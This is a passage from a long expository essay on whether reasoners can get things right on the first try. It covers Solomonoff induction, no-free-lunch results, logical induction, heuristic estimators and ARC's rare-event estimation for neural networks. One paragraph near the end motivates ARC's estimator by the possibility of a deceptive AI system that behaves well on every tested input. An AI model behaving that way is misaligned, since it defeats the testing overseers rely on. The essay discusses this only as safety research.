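Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks that ideal reasoners would need far less data than people use. His essay *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) discusses a story from 1919, when Arthur Eddington was leading expeditions to test general relativity during a solar eclipse. A journalist supposedly asked Einstein what he would do if the observations contradicted his theory, and Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct.

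Yudkowsky argues that Einstein's confidence may have been reasonable. He measures evidence in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. Picking one theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, since 2^27 is about 134 million. A test that only one wrong theory in a million would pass provides about 20 bits and still leaves about 100 wrong theories. Einstein must therefore have had a great deal of evidence before the right equations could occur to him. It would be an odd coincidence if he had just enough evidence to think of the theory but too little to trust it.

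The economist Robin Hanson objected that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein may have been lucky. In 1867, for example, the physicist William Thomson proposed that atoms were vortices in the ether, a substance that physicists thought filled space. The theory was elegant enough to attract researchers for about two decades, but it was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that theorists don't propose quintillions of complex wrong theories for every right one. Even if nine in ten of their theories are wrong, they must have a lot of evidence to guess right that often.

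This reply doesn't justify Einstein's confidence. Narrowing 100 million theories down to ten takes about 23 bits, which is most of the evidence needed to find the right one. But a theorist who picks one of the ten at random has only a 10% chance of being right, and needs about ten more bits to reach 99%. A correct guess can therefore show that someone had a lot of evidence without showing that they had enough to be confident.

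Einstein also had much more evidence than a day of casual observation could provide. Astronomers had tracked Mercury precisely enough to know that its orbit was shifting by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allowed, and experimenters had shown very accurately that different materials fall at the same rate. He could be confident about the eclipse in advance because others had already made these measurements.

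### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes the argument much further. In the story, people on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 see stars changing brightness in a pattern, one star per second. The pattern forms a grid of 4,194,304 bits, and another grid arrives every ten years. After the first grid, people are left with two theories, one that it is a view of objects in a five-dimensional space and the other that it is a kind of computation. The first 128 bits of the next grid favour the five-dimensional theory. The third grid forces a major revision of the physics, but by the fifth, people are predicting the grids almost exactly.

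While they wait, the physicists in the story test theories by showing bright students only the first 32 rows of a grid and checking how well the students' theories predict the other 224. This is a sensible test because it helps distinguish theories that capture a real pattern from those that merely fit the rows the students saw. However, it cannot expose an error that affects all 256 rows equally.

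Yudkowsky then claims that, in the real world, a superintelligence watching a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, because one more bit cannot, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and repetitive data contains less information than its length suggests. But he thinks people come nowhere near this limit.

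A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the webcam would not show the evidence a reasoner needs. Under Newton's law of gravitation, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons, which would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. A webcam therefore shows two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence that masses do not attract.

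To explain the fall by attraction, the reasoner has to suppose that something off screen is about 10^25 times as heavy as anything it can see. Other explanations look simpler, such as that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. More frames would not help much, because frame 2,001 of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment in the 1790s to measure the attraction between two objects, with heavy lead balls in an enclosure that kept out draughts.

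Yudkowsky and titotal disagree partly because titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the reasoner would find general relativity fairly probable, when Yudkowsky claims only that it would consider the theory. The spaceship explanation makes this weaker claim more plausible than titotal allows, since Einstein's route to general relativity began with the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same. But if the two can't be told apart from inside a small room, the video can't show which one is causing the fall.

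Zero-shot reasoning requires identifying the right theory, not just including it in a long list, because someone who has to build a lander must know which theory to use. titotal points out that the pictures of an apple and of grass in the essay were computer graphics, made with software that used neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner that confidently deduced either theory from them would have been wrong about the world that produced the pictures.

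### No free lunch

Even a very clever reasoner can't work out which explanation is right from the evidence alone when several fit it equally well. Suppose someone has seen the Sun rise on 1,000 mornings and must predict whether it will rise on each of the next three. There are eight possible continuations, all consistent with the record. The table shows how many mornings each of two guesses would get right in each case.

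| What happens | Guess: yes, yes, yes | Guess: yes, no, yes |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 3 | 2 |
| yes, yes, no | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no, yes | 2 | 3 |
| yes, no, no | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes, no | 1 | 0 |
| no, no, yes | 1 | 2 |
| no, no, no | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other guess also averages 1.5, because each morning's prediction is right in exactly four of the eight cases. If all the continuations are equally likely, the 1,000 earlier sunrises make no difference. David Wolpert proved general versions of this result in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Averaged over every way the world could be, no learning method does better than any other on cases it has not seen. People call such results "no free lunch" theorems.

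The reasoner can expect to do better than chance by assuming that some continuations are more likely than others. Suppose it gives a 50% chance to a law that makes the Sun rise every morning, and divides the other 50% equally among the eight continuations. Guessing "yes, yes, yes" now gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 mornings right on average.

This assumption cannot come from the data alone, because the reasoner needs it to infer anything about new cases from the data. Zhu's phrase "arbitrarily novel" therefore can't include every logically possible world. A zero-shot reasoner has to start with assumptions that suit the world it is in, and its confidence can be justified only as far as those assumptions are.

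### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a precise way to assume that the world is simple. His method, Solomonoff induction, treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produces the observations. A program of length L bits gets a starting weight of 2^−L, so a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times as much weight as a 20-bit one. The method discards the programs that contradict the observations, then predicts the next observation by combining the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights.

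Suppose the observations so far are 0101010101. A 10-bit program might print 01 forever, and a 20-bit program might print 01 five times and then only 1s. Both match the observations, but the shorter program prints 0 next and the longer one prints 1. If these were the only two programs left, the method would give 0 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

The method comes with a remarkable guarantee. Suppose the observations are a string of 0s and 1s, and the true hypothesis is a program of K bits that gives a probability for each new digit. The error at each step is the difference between the probability that the method gives to a 1 and the true probability. The expected total of the squared errors, over an infinite number of predictions, is at most

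K ln 2 / 2.

For a true hypothesis of 1,000 bits, this is about 347.

The proof is short. The true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^−K, so the method gives any string of observations at least 2^−K times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The natural logarithm of the method's probability is therefore at most K ln 2 below that of the true hypothesis. An error of size d in one prediction widens this gap by at least 2d² on average, so the expected sum of the squared errors is at most half of K ln 2.

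If the total squared error is at most 347, the average over a million predictions is at most 0.000347. But this doesn't limit the error on the first prediction. The squared error of a single prediction is at most 1, so getting the first one completely wrong would use up less than 0.3% of the total allowed. Large errors can also come late. Two programs might give the same results for how air behaves on Earth but different results for Mars, so the method could predict Earth's weather perfectly for years and still be badly wrong about the first landing on Mars.

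If natural processes followed programs drawn at random according to these weights, the method would be calibrated from its first prediction. But nobody knows whether short programs are more likely in this way. The weights also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes a program's length by at most the length of a translator between them, which hardly matters in the long run. But a 100-bit translator can change a program's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, which could reverse a first prediction. Solomonoff's guarantee therefore applies to few-shot reasoning. Confidence in a first attempt has to come from the starting weights, much as an assessor with no test results gets her confidence from her initial 90%.

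No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, either. To find which programs match the next observation, it would have to determine which of them will ever produce another output, and Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Computers can approximate Solomonoff induction by running more programs for longer, but they can't generally calculate how close the approximation is.

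### Can any rule learn everything?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable sequence, so this limitation is not specific to Solomonoff's method. For any program that predicts the next digit of a binary sequence, a second program can run the predictor at each step and print the digit to which it assigns the lower probability. The predictor is then wrong every time, even though the sequence follows a simple rule that a computer can carry out.

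Solomonoff induction avoids this argument only because no computer can run it. Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher of science, argues in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2019) that a version of Putnam's argument defeats it anyway.

People, unlike rocks on Mars, might work out what the reasoner expects and do the opposite. This matters for Zhu's example of making a trillion dollars in three years. If rival traders can predict what a reasoner's method will recommend, they can take positions that make the recommendation fail. The reasoner then needs more computing power than its rivals, or some way to keep its method hidden.

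Dai's doubts about formalising induction go further than Putnam's. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), he imagines that aliens hand us a box and claim that it can tell whether any program will eventually stop. No computer can do this, so the claim is false under every hypothesis in Solomonoff induction. People would be sceptical too, but they would not give it a probability of exactly zero. We could enlarge the set of hypotheses to include such boxes, but the aliens could then offer a box that can tell whether any statement is true in the formal language we used to define the larger set. The mathematician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently powerful formal language cannot define truth for its own statements, so the larger set would not include this new box.

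Dai's second argument resembles Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twelve words". For any exact rule that assigns probabilities to whole numbers, we can describe a number as the smallest one whose probability is below some extremely small amount. That description is short, so a rule that favours everything with a short description should give the number a reasonable probability, but by definition this rule gives it an extremely small one.

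Solomonoff induction would still predict the box's first million answers with a small total error, even though it gives no probability to the aliens' explanation, because a fairly short program can reproduce those answers. If the program is given the number of the first million programs that eventually stop, it can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. That number takes only 20 bits to write down. Dai's argument still counts against the hope that one formal rule could capture everything people mean by learning from experience, but it does less to show that a rule good enough for rockets is impossible.

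### How far ahead anyone can predict

Knowing the exact laws would not be enough for some predictions. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. If an initial error δ grows as δe^(λt), it reaches the largest error we can tolerate, Δ, after a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Because of the logarithm, making the measurement ten times more precise always adds the same amount of time, however precise it already was.

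The astronomer Jacques Laskar found that errors in the calculated positions of the inner planets grow roughly tenfold every ten million years. If we know Earth's position to within 15 metres, the error in our prediction is 150 metres after ten million years, but 150 million kilometres, the distance from Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. If we measured Earth's position a million times more precisely, to within about a hundredth of a millimetre, the error would take only 60 million years longer to grow that large.

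A journey to Mars takes months, so this kind of chaos hardly matters to someone planning a route. Weather becomes unpredictable much sooner. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), estimated that useful forecasts of day-to-day weather reach about ten days ahead, and that reducing errors in the starting measurements tenfold would extend this by up to five days. A superintelligence choosing a landing date months in advance could not know the exact winds on that day.

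A reasoner that can't predict the wind exactly could still be confident of landing a spacecraft safely if the craft could cope with any likely wind. Landers measure their height and speed on the way down and adjust their engines, so the plan doesn't depend on an exact forecast. Chaos limits how well a reasoner can predict, but it often rules out fewer plans than it seems to.

### Can an agent do without a world model?

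*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent cannot avoid the difficulty of learning an accurate world model by learning directly which actions work, as some researchers have hoped AI systems could. The proof covers agents that can pursue many different goals, each with up to n steps in a given order. An agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens, Everitt and Abel show how to recover an approximate world model from such an agent just by giving it goals and observing its choices.

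Suppose an agent knows how to operate a valve that opens on 30% of attempts. We let it choose between two goals for the next 100 attempts: at most k openings, or more than k. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. A perfect agent chooses more than k openings when k is small, and switches when k reaches about 30. We can learn the valve's success rate to within about one percentage point by finding where the agent switches, without operating the valve ourselves.

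Richens and colleagues use choices like this to recover the probability of every outcome of every action. When δ is small and n is large, the error in the recovered model shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model of their surroundings, even if they often fail. In experiments, the method also recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals.

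The proof does not apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues show that nobody can learn anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices. A machine that can do only one thing, such as carry out one memorised landing, doesn't need a general model either.

For zero-shot reasoning, the result means that an agent able to carry out many different long plans on Mars must already have an accurate model of Mars in some form, and no other skill can replace it. But the theorem does not explain how the agent acquired the model, which might have taken millions of failures. It also allows the model to leave out rare events, because an event that happens once in a million attempts barely affects the agent's success rate. Someone seeking extreme confidence may most need to know about those events.

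The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other. It therefore doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, such as crashing a lander, which make a first attempt so important.

### When mistakes are permanent

Many theories of learning similarly assume that an agent can always recover, because such an agent can learn by trying everything. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). They studied asymptotically optimal agents, which are guaranteed to end up acting as well as possible in any computable environment. They proved that such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1 if, roughly, its rewards in the true environment never settle close to the maximum possible.

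For example, an agent might face a row of unfamiliar buttons. In some possible environment, pressing the last button leads to far greater rewards than anything the agent has found so far. To guarantee that it does as well as possible in that environment, the agent has to try the button eventually. If the button is deadly in the real environment, an agent that meets this guarantee will die.

An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee and leaving some buttons alone, at the risk of missing something good. It then needs another way to find out which buttons are safe. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that learns from a mentor and eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor.

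In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied how often such an agent would need to ask. In their model, each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Small risks therefore compound over time, as they do across the parts of Zhu's conjunctive plans.

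They found that, in the worst case, an agent either has to keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But under two conditions, the agent can ask less and less often while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. The mentor's way of choosing actions has to be something the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, and what the agent learns in one situation has to apply to similar ones.

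In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Juan Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result to environments where the agent's actions affect which situations it faces later, including ones it can't escape. Both the number of questions and the total loss compared with the mentor grow more slowly than the number of decisions. If the number of questions grew as the square root of the number of decisions, for example, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 decisions but only 1,000 in its first million.

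### Does asking for help count?

Zhu's "zero" is the number of failed attempts, and an agent that asks a mentor before every dangerous step may never make one. But the mentor's answer is a demonstration, which Zhu considers roughly equivalent to a failed attempt. On that view, the agent is doing few-shot reasoning, using lessons someone else has already learned.

The mentor's knowledge also has to come from somewhere, so when a task is new to everyone, an agent can't ask someone who has done it before. A new pilot can ask an instructor how to land an aircraft, but in 1969 nobody could tell Apollo 11's crew from experience how to land on the Moon.

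Knowing when to ask is nevertheless part of zero-shot reasoning, because the agent must recognise that it doesn't know enough. Plaut and colleagues' agents compare each new situation with those the mentor has already helped with, and ask for help when the new one is too different. This works only if the agent measures difference in the right way. The air on Mars is similar in density to the air high above Earth, so an agent that compared only density might not ask about a Martian dust storm.

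## How should a reasoner judge what it cannot prove?

Even a reasoner with an accurate world model has to work out what the model implies, and it may have to act before it finds a proof. The theorem about ACAS X concerns only three equations of motion, but proving it took hundreds of hours. A reasoner with less time needs another way to decide how confident to be in a claim that it could in principle settle just by thinking.

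### Why probability theory is not enough

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish logical uncertainty from uncertainty about the world. Suppose a computer is about to print a 0 or a 1. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we are uncertain about the world and have to look at the coin. If it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, our uncertainty is logical, and we need time to calculate but no new observations.

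Ordinary probability theory can express doubt about the coin but not about the digit. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because in logic a true mathematical statement follows from any statement. We are certain that 1 + 1 = 2, so the rule requires us to be certain about the digit too. The same argument gives every theorem a probability of 1, including theorems that nobody has thought of yet. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give it a 10% chance of being a 7, but that breaks the rule.

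We could apply the rule only after somebody has proved that A implies B. That would allow 10%, but also 99%, because it doesn't determine which probability to use before there is a proof.

### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI filled this gap with an imaginary stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A slow process proves theorems one after another while traders look for mispriced shares.

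Each trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit its prices. Older arguments for probability theory require beliefs that nobody could exploit with any set of bets. This criterion is weaker, because it considers only bets that a polynomial-time program could find.

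For example, suppose a program will output a single number, and the reasoner gives a 60% chance to "the output is 0" and a 60% chance to "the output is 1". A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20. At most one of the statements is true, so the trader owes at most $1 and makes at least 20 cents. If the reasoner kept making this mistake about new programs, the trader's profit would grow without limit. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion must learn to give such pairs probabilities that add up to at most about 100%, even before anyone has run the programs.

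Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only when a proof appeared, their prices would measure whether a statement is provable. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares under every combination of true and false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. A share in a statement and a share in its negation are then worth $1 together, even if neither is ever proved.

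They also showed that a computer can produce such prices. Their algorithm merges all the traders into a single firm, giving each a limited budget. Every day it looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. If the firm would buy a share at the current price, the price should go up, and if it would sell, the price should go down. Because the traders' orders must change smoothly with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices needs no further adjustment. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these to keep the firm's possible gain on day n below 1/2^n dollars, so its total gain can never exceed $1. If any one trader could make unlimited profits, the firm would make them too, so no trader can.

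### What the market learns, and when

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many results from this criterion. Suppose an efficient program lists an endless series of theorems. The reasoner's probability for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if a proof would take far longer than n days to find, because the reasoner learns the pattern before it can check each case. If the digits of π have no pattern that an efficient program could exploit, the reasoner learns to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10% for large n.

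The calibration theorem applies to an endless series of statements that will each eventually be proved or disproved. Suppose we track the fraction of true statements among those to which the reasoner gives a probability between, say, 60% and 70%. If that fraction converges, its limit is between 60% and 70%. If it doesn't, it keeps returning to that range but can stay outside for long stretches, because the reasoner may assign probabilities to many more statements before it learns whether the early ones are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result for cases where the answers arrive soon enough.

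None of this helps on a first attempt. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion would still satisfy it if its probabilities for the first billion days were replaced with arbitrary numbers, because a trader can make only a finite profit from a finite number of bad days. A logical inductor could therefore give a 99% chance of success on launch day to a rocket that will fail. Solomonoff induction also allows a bad first prediction, but its total error has a numerical limit.

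The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it has no way to prioritise questions. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Zhu presumably had it in mind when he credited MIRI with formalising aspects of logical uncertainty. The algorithm shows that a single exact standard can cover much of what people mean by sensible belief about mathematics, but a planner needs a good answer to one question by a deadline.

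### Counting twin primes without a proof

A different approach is to base the estimate on an explicit argument rather than a long record of earlier questions. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a habit of mathematicians. If they know how likely A and B are but not how the two are related, they treat them as independent and multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that both are true. They revise the estimate if somebody points out a connection.

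Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. We can estimate how many lie below one million because a number near x is prime with a probability of about 1/ln x. If x and x + 2 are independent, both are prime with a probability of about 1/(ln x)². Adding up these probabilities for every x below one million gives about 6,250 pairs.

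But x and x + 2 are related. If x is odd, so is x + 2. Independence would give a 1/4 chance that neither number is even, whereas the real chance is 1/2, so the estimate should double. For divisibility by 3, independence gives a chance of (2/3)² = 4/9 that neither number is a multiple. The real chance is 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the estimate should shrink by a factor of (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. Larger primes change the estimate less.

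| Divisibility taken into account | Estimate | Compared with the true count of 8,169 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,250 | 24% too low |
| By 2 | 12,500 | 53% too high |
| By 2 and 3 | 9,370 | 15% too high |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 8,790 | 8% too high |
| By 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,540 | 5% too high |
| By every prime | 8,250 | 1% too high |

If twin primes were scattered at random with this density, the count would typically differ from 8,250 by about √8,250, or 91. The actual difference is 81, so the count gives no evidence that the argument leaves out anything important.

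The same method can answer questions that testing cannot settle. For example, SHA-256 is a widely used procedure that scrambles data into 256 bits, and we might ask whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros. There are 2^256 inputs, far too many to try. If each one independently has a 1 in 2^256 chance of producing all zeros, the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

Mathematicians have long relied on arguments like this. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions one that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave for Fermat's last theorem in 1971, more than two decades before Andrew Wiles published a proof. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for over 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they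 were judging their own arguments and had no formal rule for rejecting bad ones.

### When the assumption fails

The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Yet the plain argument for twin primes applies just as well to pairs that differ by 1. It predicts about 6,250 of them below a million, and infinitely many in total with probability 1.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities cover only the element of chance, such as how far the count might differ from 8,250, and not the possibility that somebody will notice a connection that overturns the whole estimate. This second doubt matters more for zero-shot reasoning. It plays the same role as the chance that the argument is unsound in Ord and colleagues' formula, and the estimate doesn't show how large it is.

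Assuming independence also made backup programs look far safer than they were. Christiano and colleagues use the assumption more cautiously, as a starting guess that they expect to correct. But a planner who has to act now may not have time to correct it.

### What would make an estimate trustworthy?

To turn the habit into a formal method, Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator. This is an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. A proof checker needs only one valid proof to settle a question. An estimator has to weigh all the arguments together, because a new one can overturn the others. They list six properties that a good estimator should have:

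- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates, and the same goes for multiples.
- If someone supplies a proof that a quantity is not negative, the estimate is not negative, whatever other arguments it receives.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that two quantities are related, its estimate of their product is the product of its estimates.

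Simple rules fail to satisfy all six properties. Suppose an estimator always returns the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with nothing else known. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) always add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1. The estimator returns 1/2 for each, so its estimates add up to 2 instead of 1. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

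They deliberately left out a seventh property, that every valid argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth, because some valid arguments make the estimate worse. In the twin primes example, the point about even numbers is correct, but on its own it turns an estimate that was 24% too low into one that is 53% too high. A reasoner that stops after an arbitrary number of good arguments can therefore end up with a worse estimate than it started with.

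*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates 6,250 pairs, and can predict from the same arguments that this is 2,000 too low, it should have estimated 8,250. A more direct requirement is that the errors should average zero over some large class of problems. The paper examines two such classes and finds obstacles to building an estimator that achieves this in either. The properties that would justify trusting an estimator are therefore still mostly goals. Even an estimator with all of them could be badly wrong about a single case if nobody had given it a crucial argument.

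### Short proofs about a small neural network

Neural networks are a good test of these ideas because a trained network is fully specified mathematically, yet proving anything useful about a large one is not feasible. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated how short a proof about a network's performance could be. They trained 151 small, simple versions of the transformer, the design behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

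Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks pick the largest input by studying their internal numbers. Each network gives more weight to larger inputs, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copies the input with the most weight. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

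| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 2^47 (140 trillion) |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.31% | 2^25 (34 million) |
| Use most of the explanation | 70.2% | 2^21 (2 million) |

The middle proof works because of how these networks are designed. If a network is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it must be right on the more complicated inputs built from the same numbers. This proof needs about four million times fewer operations than trying everything and loses less than five percentage points. The shortest proof cuts the operations by another factor of 16 but loses 25 points.

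The loss comes from the parts of a network that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume that those parts do as much damage as they could, and it may have to add together worst cases that can never occur at the same time. Avoiding some of these impossible combinations raised the shortest proof's guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%. Proofs of the same length also gave better guarantees for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, because a good explanation leads to a short proof with a strong guarantee.

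The worst-case assumption makes bounds much looser as networks grow. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 10. A proof that doesn't account for how they combine has to allow for 100. In a network with many layers, each layer can magnify the errors from the one before. Gross and colleagues found that even in their tiny networks, some of these bounds were orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors cancel, and suggest settling for heuristic arguments about what typically happens.

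### Estimating behaviour without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where Christiano and colleagues developed heuristic estimators, has taken up this suggestion. It wants to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic, even if that is too rare to show up in tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^−18. Checking the three individual probabilities takes about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe would take about 10^18.

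Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) began with a simpler case than real networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the task was to find a given network's average output over random inputs.

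The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many inputs and average the results. Wu and colleagues calculate the average from the weights instead. For example, if a single unit's total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit replaces negative totals with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

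Later layers are harder because their totals depend on one another and no longer follow an exact bell curve. The algorithm carries forward the averages, then the correlations between pairs of units, then measures of how groups of three or more vary together. For wide networks, each further level of detail reduces the squared error by a factor of roughly n, the number of units in a layer. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling. The proof covers a restricted class of unit functions and applies to the average error over random networks, so individual networks can be exceptions.

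In experiments with 256 units per layer, the method's advantage over sampling shrank as networks got deeper. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 on networks with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has yet tuned it for real hardware.

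The results for rare events matter more for first attempts. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an internal value would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, their typical error was under 30%. Drawing 5,695 samples would give only a 1% chance of seeing such an event even once, so sampling would usually give an estimate of zero. The method outperformed sampling and three other methods until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer still.

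### Trained networks

Training changes the weights in ways that break the method's assumptions. The algorithm can ignore patterns involving many units at once in a random network because they have little effect, but a trained network may depend on a few of them. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. The network learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

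In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, described some earlier evidence from small trained language models. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal values estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did, but worse than methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrected for the search.

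ARC's hope for large trained networks depends on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is roughly that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that would let an estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same amount of time. An explanation could simply contain the answer, so the estimator is tested on questions picked at random after the explanation is fixed. The argument for the conjecture is that if a network's behaviour differs from a simple estimate by more than chance would allow, something in the network's structure must be responsible, and an explanation can describe it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture is bold. It would mean that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

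An estimator of this kind must also avoid generalising from examples. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but the network outputs 1 on all of the first 100 inputs anyone tries. A person would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. ARC's estimator should count those 100 cases but keep assuming an average of 0 for the rest until it receives an explanation. The rule is there because a deceptive AI system might behave well on every input that people test. But the rule also makes the estimator completely dependent on its explanations. If one is missing, the estimate can be wildly wrong even where a few samples would have revealed the mistake.

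Finding the explanation may be the hardest part. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account from 2026, says most cryptographers believe a program can be disguised so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it does. If a network's weights were disguised this way, studying them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. The same account acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of the kind of reasoning it wants, and does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding and using structure. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet".

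So far, proofs about networks give guarantees only for tiny networks or with weak bounds. The estimates can be much closer to the truth and can cover rare failures, but people would have to test how accurate the estimates are on a new trained network.

### How well do language models judge their own proofs?

Language models already give informal estimates of this kind whenever they state a confidence level. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on ProofGrid, a set of tasks that involve writing, checking and repairing proofs in very simple formal languages. A program checks the answers. The problems use abstract symbols, so remembering mathematical facts helps little.

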